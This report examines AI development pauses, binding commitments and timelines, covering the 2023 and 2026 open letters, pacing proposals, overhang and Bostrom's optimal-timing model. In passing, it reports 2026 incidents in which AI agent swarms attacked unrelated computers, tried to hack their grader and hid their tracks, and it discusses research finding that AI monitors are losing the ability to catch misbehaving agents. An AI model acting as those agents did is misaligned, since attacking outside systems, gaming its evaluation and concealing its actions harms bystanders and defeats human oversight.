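# Binding commitments and long pauses in building AGI when it may come within a lifetime

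## What a pause, a binding commitment and a short timeline are

A pause in AI development is a deliberate stop in building AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed term or until someone has met a stated condition. Most people who ask for a pause worry that systems at least as capable as humans may arrive soon, and that nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under control. A pause would give more time for safety research, lawmaking and public debate. It would also delay any good the systems might do, especially in medicine, and a developer that paused alone might only let a less careful one take the lead. A company or government can also sincerely promise to stop at some later point, then find strong reasons to continue when that point comes. This is why people are interested in binding commitments, which are promises that are hard to break or carry a penalty if broken.

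### The systems and their builders

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is an AI system far more able than people in nearly every field of thought, though writers define it differently. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), means AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A prohibition on superintelligence would apply earlier under Hardin's definition, perhaps even before AGI, because a system could outperform everyone at most tasks and still do very badly at the rest.

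On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In US government documents since then, "Super Intelligence" can mean any AI. This report uses the term in its older sense.

A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI systems of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual examples in 2026. The definition is relative, so a rule for "frontier developers" may cover different firms in different years.

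### Within a lifetime, or within a few years

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. It is short when much of the probability falls within a few years. People often confuse the belief that AGI may come within a lifetime, meaning some decades, with the belief that it may come within a few years, but a timeline distinguishes them.

Suppose one official gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in the next five years and an 85% chance of arriving in the next fifty, while a colleague says 70% and 90%. Both would say, with nearly the same confidence, that AGI may come within their lifetime. But if they want a treaty that would take five years to negotiate, the first official thinks there is an 85% chance of finishing it before AGI arrives, and the colleague thinks there is a 30% chance. The colleague will look for something that can take effect sooner,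 even if it is cruder. The first official has time to build institutions, but a promise that may have to last fifty years must be kept by many successors who never made it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has the shorter horizon in mind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares politics and AI to Treebeard and the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the walking tree takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down the forest. Hardin reports that leading experts allow slightly longer and believe superintelligence is less than ten years away.

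Many people believe AGI may come within a lifetime without believing it could arrive at any moment. They can't give the second belief as a reason for committing now, but they can still argue that treaties and regulators take decades to mature, or that a promise is easiest to get while nobody knows who will be ahead when it has to be kept.

### Kinds of pause

People who say they want a pause may want very different things, and one difference is who stops. A single company can stop immediately on its own, but it then bears all the losses while its competitors carry on. Stopping every developer in a country takes a law or an agreement among the firms. Stopping every developer in the world takes an agreement among states and some form of verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

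Pauses also differ in when they begin. Some begin immediately, while others begin only after a trigger, which is a measured event that puts the commitment into force. For example, a developer might promise to halt once one of its models can, in tests, carry out most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. This is called a conditional commitment. The condition can also be what others do, as when one company offers to stop if its rivals do. Conditional commitments are easier to sign because signers don't have to give up anything they are already doing. For the same reason, a signature is weaker evidence of what the signer will do when the condition is met.

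Pauses also differ in their exit condition, which is whatever ends them. A six-month pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Other pauses last until somebody shows that a danger has gone or that a safeguard works. A few people want a pause with no exit condition at all. These categories overlap in practice, because officials can renew a fixed term repeatedly, and a pause that depends on a demonstration nobody can give becomes permanent without anyone having voted for that.

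Finally, pauses differ in scope. Most proposals would stop only the most capable systems and leave everything else alone, from medical imaging to the chatbots already on sale. A wider pause would also halt research into better algorithms and chips. The argument for it is that computing power gets cheaper and methods improve, so the forbidden system gets easier to build every year and a narrow ban gets harder to police. The argument against it is that it would mean policing ordinary science.

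Pacing, unlike a pause, slows the growth of capability without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". It means that companies take long enough over each model to align it (make it reliably do what they intend) and put safeguards around it, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

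A pause and a binding commitment are less distinct than Amodei makes them sound. If a developer may not start its next model until evaluators are satisfied with the present one, and they are not satisfied, the developer has paused. How long the pause lasts depends on the evaluators' standard, which is effectively an exit condition.

### Promises that bind and promises that do not

Someone saving for a house who tells the family that part of each month's pay will now go into savings has stated an intention. Putting the money into an account with a heavy penalty for early withdrawal is a binding commitment, because the penalty discourages the saver from spending it even when a holiday looks more attractive than a house. This is an example of precommitment, a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it harder to choose, so that a later self (or, for a company or state, a successor)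 keeps to the plan. Binding is a matter of degree, since the saver can still pay the penalty and withdraw the money.

Much of what people in AI call a commitment is a statement of intent. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he thinks it possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic came to believe differently, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but Anthropic would be the judge of the evidence, and he attached no penalty to a change of mind. An agreement that President Trump signed with technology executives in September 2026 has the same weakness. Webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Statements of intent have some value because critics can later quote them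 back at the speaker, but embarrassment is a small penalty compared with the prize for building AGI first.

### Who has asked for time, and how much

MacAskill and a fellow philosopher, Toby Ord, promoted the longest delay anyone has seriously proposed, which they called the long reflection. It would delay irreversible steps such as settling other star systems, not the building of AI. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing, then work out what is worth doing before taking any such step. In *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines people free to "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". In interviews in 2018, MacAskill put the length at tens of thousands of years, and once at perhaps a million. He compared spending ten thousand years this way, in a future of billions, to the few minutes a person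 might spend thinking before choosing a career.

The two philosophers addressed this proposal to humanity at large, not to any particular government or company. The reflection would start once the danger has passed, and MacAskill imagined that people would by then have technology far beyond today's, including AI systems that supply moral arguments while people keep the final judgement. AGI could therefore come before the long reflection, whereas a pause in building AGI is meant to help people get through the danger. Critics include the economist Robin Hanson, who called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 reply that appears in the reading list of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*. MacAskill now treats the idea more loosely, and *Viatopia* presents it as one of several possible proposals for a society in a good position to steer.

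The proposal that made "pause" a common term in AI was far more modest. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on other AI could continue.

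The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no general pause followed. It did not define how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". It also called for a pause of "at least" six months without specifying what would end it, or what should happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months. Later drafters have had to consider both gaps.

The Future of Life Institute's next call for a pause, the Statement on Superintelligence, set no fixed length. Launched on 22 October 2025, the one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and until it has "strong public buy-in". The statement is not addressed to anyone, though only governments could impose such a prohibition. More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening, by the institute's count, and the total has since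 passed 134,000. Early signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

Signers disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said in a comment that Hardin quotes that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The wording fits both readings. Which one is right depends on whether anyone can ever meet the two conditions. The statement names no body to declare a scientific consensus and no vote or poll to establish buy-in.

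On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026); the number of signatories later rose to 1,386. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development across the whole frontier.

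The signatories gave no duration because they were not asking for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the letter asks only for the option to pause or slow later, not for a pause or slowdown now. It is a much smaller request than the one of 2023, and signing it committed nobody to anything. It carries weight because the people who signed it could do the slowing. Their personal comments show that they still disagree widely about using the option. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, warned that the option works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that by September Amodei was asking for an actual slowdown, and that other major developers backed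 him.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangerous ones. His view concerns the first question to settle, which is whether extra time is worth having at all. If it is, the next questions are how long a pause should last, given that the losses from waiting grow every year, how a promise to pause can be kept when the temptation to break it is greatest, and who else must join before one party's pause does any good.

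## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

People who want a pause expect researchers, engineers, lawmakers and the public all to use it. Reece (2026) quotes a passage from a statement that AI company employees published in July 2026. The signatories want the option of more time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The extra time will help only if people use it well and what they produce keeps working after development resumes and the systems get stronger.

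### Time for alignment research

During a pause, researchers would study existing AI systems to find out why these systems sometimes do things nobody wanted and how to prevent it. Developers would then use the resulting methods on the next, more powerful systems, which would be less likely to escape control.

The weakest step is from existing systems to more powerful ones, and Amodei thinks it would have failed in 2023. He writes that the question for anyone who wanted a pause then was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment on them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

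Amodei changed his mind recently. As late as January 2026, he held that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them, and Puel adds that they hid their tracks.

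Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers spent them on alignment, but he doesn't say by how much. The incidents are good evidence that current models misbehave in ways worth studying, but they don't show that two years would be enough to fix the problem. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since the coordinated slowdown he wants would let the leading companies keep their advantage. His estimate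 may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want one from somebody else as well.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued the opposite in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Engineers rarely get anything complicated right the first time, so they build it, see what fails and correct it. A pause would break this loop by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Belrose wrote, people working on alignment had no general system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She thought little of that work helped and some of it was misleading, and she expected a pause to bring another such period.

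Belrose and Amodei largely agree about a pause in 2023. The objection is weaker against a pause that starts now, because researchers would keep the models of 2026, which nobody understands well. It gets stronger the longer the pause lasts, since researchers will eventually have learned most of what they can from those models. Some people therefore prefer a conditional pause, which would start later and leave researchers with stronger models to study. The risk is that the tests meant to trigger it won't do so in time.

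### Time for security, laws and public debate

A small pause in 2026 improved security somewhat. In August the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. The institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests and promised that before restarting them it would tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs the tests. Several teams worked on the changes, and by 1 October they were able to resume most testing, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

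The institute knew what had gone wrong and controlled nearly everything it needed to fix. A developer guarding its models against theft by a foreign state doesn't know which weakness the thief will use, and it can't make a hospital update its software. This is the weak step in the security argument for a pause, because defenders may not use the extra time, and attackers can spend it getting better at using the models already in circulation. A pause does help defenders in one way, by slowing the improvement of the attackers' tools.

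Lawmakers need time because AI develops much faster than legislation. Amodei noted in June 2026 that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. A bill can easily take that long. But a law written during a pause may not fit the AI that comes after it. A commentator in Lawfare complained that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, with definitions that may not cover later models. A pause makes this mistake easier, because the most capable AI would in fact stay the same while legislators drafted the law. They could leave the definitions to a regulator who can update them, but that would give the regulator a great deal of discretion.

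The argument for extra time that is hardest to oppose is that it would allow public debate. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time to deliberate is "surely a good thing". Anthropic similarly said that developers need tools for pacing so that society can prepare, in a post endorsing the July statement that *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. But debate lowers risk only if it changes what somebody does, and no procedure connects public opinion to the decision to train a model. Belrose predicted, perhaps rightly, that the question of when to lift a pause would turn into a culture war with almost no connection to the state of safety research. The alternative, though, is to leave the decision to a few executives, who have rivals and investors to think about.

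### Lives and growth

The most serious harm from a pause is that people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI led to a treatment that saved half a million people a year, and a pause delayed that treatment by two years, a million more people would die.

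Those million people would die before the postponed benefits arrived. But a pause on the most capable systems would delay less medicine than it first seems. Researchers would still have today's models and the specialised ones, and new drugs would still have to go through human trials, which take time however quickly the drugs were designed. The pause would delay only what stronger systems would have added. Supporters of a pause can also point out that an AI catastrophe would kill the patients too. How many years of lost cures a given reduction in risk is worth depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people not yet born.

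Matthew Barnett, who opposed a long pause in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, counted lost economic growth as another harm of a pause. Under many economic models, he noted, AI that can replace human labour might raise income per person by several orders of magnitude. A country can still get rich after a two-year delay, so lost growth is easier to make up than lost lives, but the delay matters much more to people who are very poor now. However, Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, and a slower arrival would give workers and governments longer to adjust.

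### What builds up while developers wait

Overhang is the computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a jump in capability when the pause ends. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, explains why such a jump could defeat the purpose of pausing. When progress is gradual, people can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they face powerful ones. A jump would take away that chance. The size of the jump depends on what has built up.

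Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause, a given budget would buy about 16 times as much computing after ten years and about 256 times as much after twenty. A pause could prevent some of this. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could cap how many they produce, or how many go into one data centre. Stopping research into better chips would be harder politically, because games consoles and scientific computers use them too.

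Better algorithms may matter more than cheaper chips. Barnett cited an estimate that, in computer vision, the computing needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every nine months. Over five years, that is about a hundredfold gain, compared with fourfold from cheaper chips. The estimate is very uncertain, and researchers who can't run large experiments would probably make slower progress. Still, a pause that stops only the big training runs lets most of this work continue.

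Such a pause might delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, while the developer's other research continues. In the group's forecasting model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher.

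A lasting freeze on the size of training runs would do much better, because developers couldn't catch up afterwards by training something bigger. Older estimates from the research group Epoch AI put growth in the largest runs' computing power at four- or fivefold a year, while better algorithms made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Using 4.5 for the first figure gives combined growth of 13.5-fold a year. If a dangerous system is five years away at that rate and governments freeze the size of the largest runs today, better algorithms alone would get there in about twelve years, so the freeze would gain about seven. To stop progress, a pause would also have to restrict research, for instance by capping the computing power that developers may spend on experiments, which Lifland favours, though people could still work out new ideas on paper.

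Stored data gets less attention. By 2023, developers had already trained their models on most of the text they could get, and people will keep writing during a pause. The more useful new data would probably come from AI systems in use, such as records of agents attempting long tasks and where they went wrong. Governments could limit how long companies keep these records, or forbid them to build new collections of training tasks. But safety researchers want the same records to study how agents fail, so a strict rule would make the pause less useful.

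The simplest way to avoid a jump is to lift the pause in stages. Belrose doubts that governments would do this carefully, and says that even a gradual exit would leave progress faster than it would otherwise have been. David Manheim replied that she was attacking a proposal nobody had made. He wanted a pause to last until permanent international regulation could replace it, so the limits would never all be lifted at once. This avoids the jump if the regulation arrives in time, but otherwise governments must choose between lifting the pause and extending it.

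### A pause that never ends

Barnett thought they would probably extend it. In 2023 he put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end. Legislators might do this openly, or they might keep renewing a short pause. In Germany, a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 became part of the country's exit from nuclear power. Or regulators might set requirements that nobody could meet, even though building AI remained legal.

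Barnett's main reason was that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. The danger that worries people most is a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. If developers had to rule that out before a pause could end, he doubted they would manage it within decades. Overhang makes this worse, since officials who fear a jump will grow more reluctant to lift the pause each year as the potential jump gets bigger.

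Barnett then argued that such a pause would get harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve, because training a dangerous system would get cheaper until a small group could afford it. Even if governments made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in about a decade. He thought a ban would eventually need something like a world government, with surveillance of ordinary people and control over what researchers publish. He compared this with governments' failure to eliminate tax havens, even though the reward for being a tax haven is far smaller than the reward for building AGI. Belrose shares his worry about enforcement, and says she would oppose even a successful global pause because enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

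This is a serious objection to a decades-long pause that stops only training. It has less force if governments also stop chips and algorithms from improving, because training then stays expensive and there are fewer people to watch. A few chip factories are much easier to police than everyone with a computer. Algorithm research is harder to police than chip factories, so the objection still holds there. Another reply is to set an end date that governments can't extend without a fresh vote, although a frightened legislature could vote to extend it.

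Barnett agreed that a global police state would be preferable to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. But he argued that the evidence for a catastrophe was too abstract, and had too little to do with how real AI systems behave, to justify such a drastic remedy. That was a fair complaint in 2023. After the incidents of 2026, it is harder to say that the concern has no basis in real systems, although none of those incidents came close to a catastrophe.

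### Belrose's other premises after three years

Much of Belrose's case rested on optimism about alignment. She thought researchers could already align GPT-4 pretty well and that their methods would keep working. One reason was that developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time to improve performance, and she argued that if a system were secretly planning murder, training would almost surely make it less likely to carry out the plan.

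This part of her case now looks weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that developers still can't guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that alignment is not solved. The incidents of 2026 show that developers haven't been able to predict what a system will do when it works as an agent, even with access to every number inside it, though the incidents don't prove that systems have secret long-term plots.

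Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disturbed it. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps, because people would have no time to notice and correct a fault. If Amodei is right that AI progress has sped up drastically because AI is helping to build itself, the jump she feared could come without a pause. Her reasoning would then support slowing down, at least in a way that doesn't create a large overhang.

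Her political premise, that governments would not agree on an international pause, has held up better so far. Her predictions about the effects of a partial pause, such as illegal labs and researchers moving to countries with laxer rules, remain untested because no country has tried one.

### How fast risk falls

One opponent of pausing would reject a five-year delay that lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. He would seriously consider one that lowered it by ten points, but he finds such a large reduction implausible. People who favour a pause replied that they expect a reduction of ten points or more. The two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand, and both are personal judgements. Belrose would say that a realistic pause would increase the risk.

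People who want to slow down disagree about how long it would take to make the risks very small. Amodei expects one or two extra years to help a great deal, and wrote in November that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small". Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI systems help with the research. Both could be right about the first two years. If the risk fell from 20% to 10% in that time, that would be a great reduction, but the risk would still be far too high.

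The measures proposed or adopted so far would provide much less than a year of extra time. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much stronger model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, on generous assumptions, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, which would cause delays of about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Even if Amodei is right about what an extra year or two would achieve, his proposals so far wouldn't provide that much time.

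The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI developers should stop rather than slow down. He compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Slowing to 50 is not enough, he writes: "You need to stop the car!" After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison depends on how thick the fog is, because a driver who can see a little way ahead gains a lot by slowing down. Amodei's claim that current models are full of insight implies that developers can see ahead.

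The best recent evidence on this, from Taylor and colleagues, is not encouraging. One of the main ways to keep an AI agent safe is to have a monitor, often another AI model, review the agent's actions or written reasoning and block anything harmful. In May 2026 the institute warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. Since then it has tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent, using tests of frontier models before their release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

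This is evidence about what happens as models get more capable, not about how much safety research achieves in a year. It supports a pause in one respect, because models can't become harder to monitor if developers don't replace them. But it also means that a developer who waits for stronger models may find them harder to study.

That matters for the main hope of getting more safety progress out of each year, which is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time at every stage of AI development, and that automated research helps a lot. If so, a year of delay would produce more progress once AI systems are good enough to do this work, which is a reason not to pause too early. But people still have to check the results, and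 they would be relying on systems whose own alignment is in doubt. The best time to pause would be when AI systems are already useful as researchers and people can still tell whether to trust them. If monitoring keeps getting harder at the present rate, that period may be short.

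## How long a pause pays

A pause is worth extending as long as each extra year lowers the risk enough to outweigh what people lose by waiting. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has tried to calculate how long that is. His answers range from no pause to several centuries, but most are under ten years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. The choice between these views affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work, and he doesn't say that the person-affecting view is the right one.

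### Now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises expected lifespan when

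(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, as other writers have described it, than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but people who refuse superintelligence will still die, as 170,000 do every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

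The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But no treatment yet stops ageing, so the figure rests on assumptions about what a superintelligence could discover and how many people would get the treatment.

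### Waiting for a safer launch

To allow for a pause, Bostrom lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. If the launch comes after t years, the expected number of years a person has left is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and p(t) is the risk of catastrophe at the time of launch. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

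In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives these as the best pauses. If risk falls by 10% a year, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
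| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long pause makes sense when the risk from AGI starts high and safety research lowers it at a modest rate. If the research is very fast, a short pause is enough, and if it is very slow, people die while they wait and get little added safety in return.

A pause of the best length can still end in a very dangerous launch. Under this formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the risk at launch is 18.6%, or slightly more than one in six, whatever it was at the start. Bostrom would answer that people who wait any longer lose more years, on average, from dying before the launch than they gain from a safer one.

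### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, so Bostrom makes each year worth 3% less than the one before. The expected 1,400 years are then worth only about 33, and the 40 years people have anyway are worth about 18. If the choice were still now or never, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 44%.

Life after superintelligence might also be better, which is a reason to hurry. Bostrom considers a case in which each year after superintelligence is twice as good as a year before it. He finds that even an enormous improvement would not always justify launching immediately, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

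Bostrom also accounts for caution, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the time they have left and dying immediately. He uses a standard formula in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. With a typical figure from health economics, doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a sensible person refuses the coin toss.

The next table adds these changes one at a time, so that the last row includes all three.

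| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none |
| Later years count 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none |
| Caution about gambles | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

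Bostrom concludes that these refinements don't overturn the basic result. That is fair for the middle two columns, where the best pause changes by a few years. But in the last column, the best pause goes from none to 29 years, back to none, and then to more than four years. When safety research is slow, the best pause depends mostly on how impatient people are and how good they expect the future to be, and no experiment can settle either. Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers.

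He also argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, favors a shorter pause, though he doesn't calculate how much shorter. Old and sick people may not live through a long pause, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

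One could object that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and that the young have the stronger claim not to be put at risk, so the best pause would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that people in poor health have less to lose, because most of these patients, though in poor health, would give up little or none of their time to improve it.

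### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn much faster once they had a system capable of AGI, because they could test the system they meant to launch and have it help with the research. He therefore separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for one year. After that it falls at 5% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on. If AGI were available today, the best pause before full deployment would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80%.

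These pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends. The good years of research end after 1.3 years because Bostrom chose that length, and he has no measurements to support it. They cut the risk by a little less than half, so people who started with a 50% risk would launch at about 26%.

If people could also choose when to build AGI, it would often be best to build it sooner. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, the risk of launching today would be 20%, and safety research before AGI lowers the risk by 5% a year. The best plan in Bostrom's model is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 18.7 years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

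This part of the paper bears most directly on policy, and it depends on people being able to keep a finished AGI without coming to harm. In the model, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. Bostrom does consider a waiting period in which the ordinary death rate doubles, which shortens the pause, but he doesn't model a system that escapes or does serious damage while researchers are still testing it. That is a serious omission after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside computers. If having an untested AGI is itself dangerous, people should be slower to build one.

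Bostrom also points out that a pause of fixed length isn't the best plan, because researchers will learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. They should launch sooner if the news is good and later if it is bad. He adds a series of tests to the model, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. When AGI is five years away, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another case, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

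### A simple rule for the length

The following rule is this report's own illustration. It leaves out most of Bostrom's refinements in order to show what makes a pause long or short.

Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if people launch today. Safety work lowers it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years the risk is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile, waiting loses a share m of the value of a successful launch each year. The expected value of launching after t years is then proportional to

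e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

One more moment of waiting loses a share m of this value. It also raises the chance of success, 1 − p, at the rate rp. Waiting is worthwhile as long as rp is greater than m(1 − p), so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

p = m/(m + r)

If today's risk is already below that level, there is no reason to pause. Otherwise the best pause lasts (1/r) × ln(p₀(m + r)/m) years.

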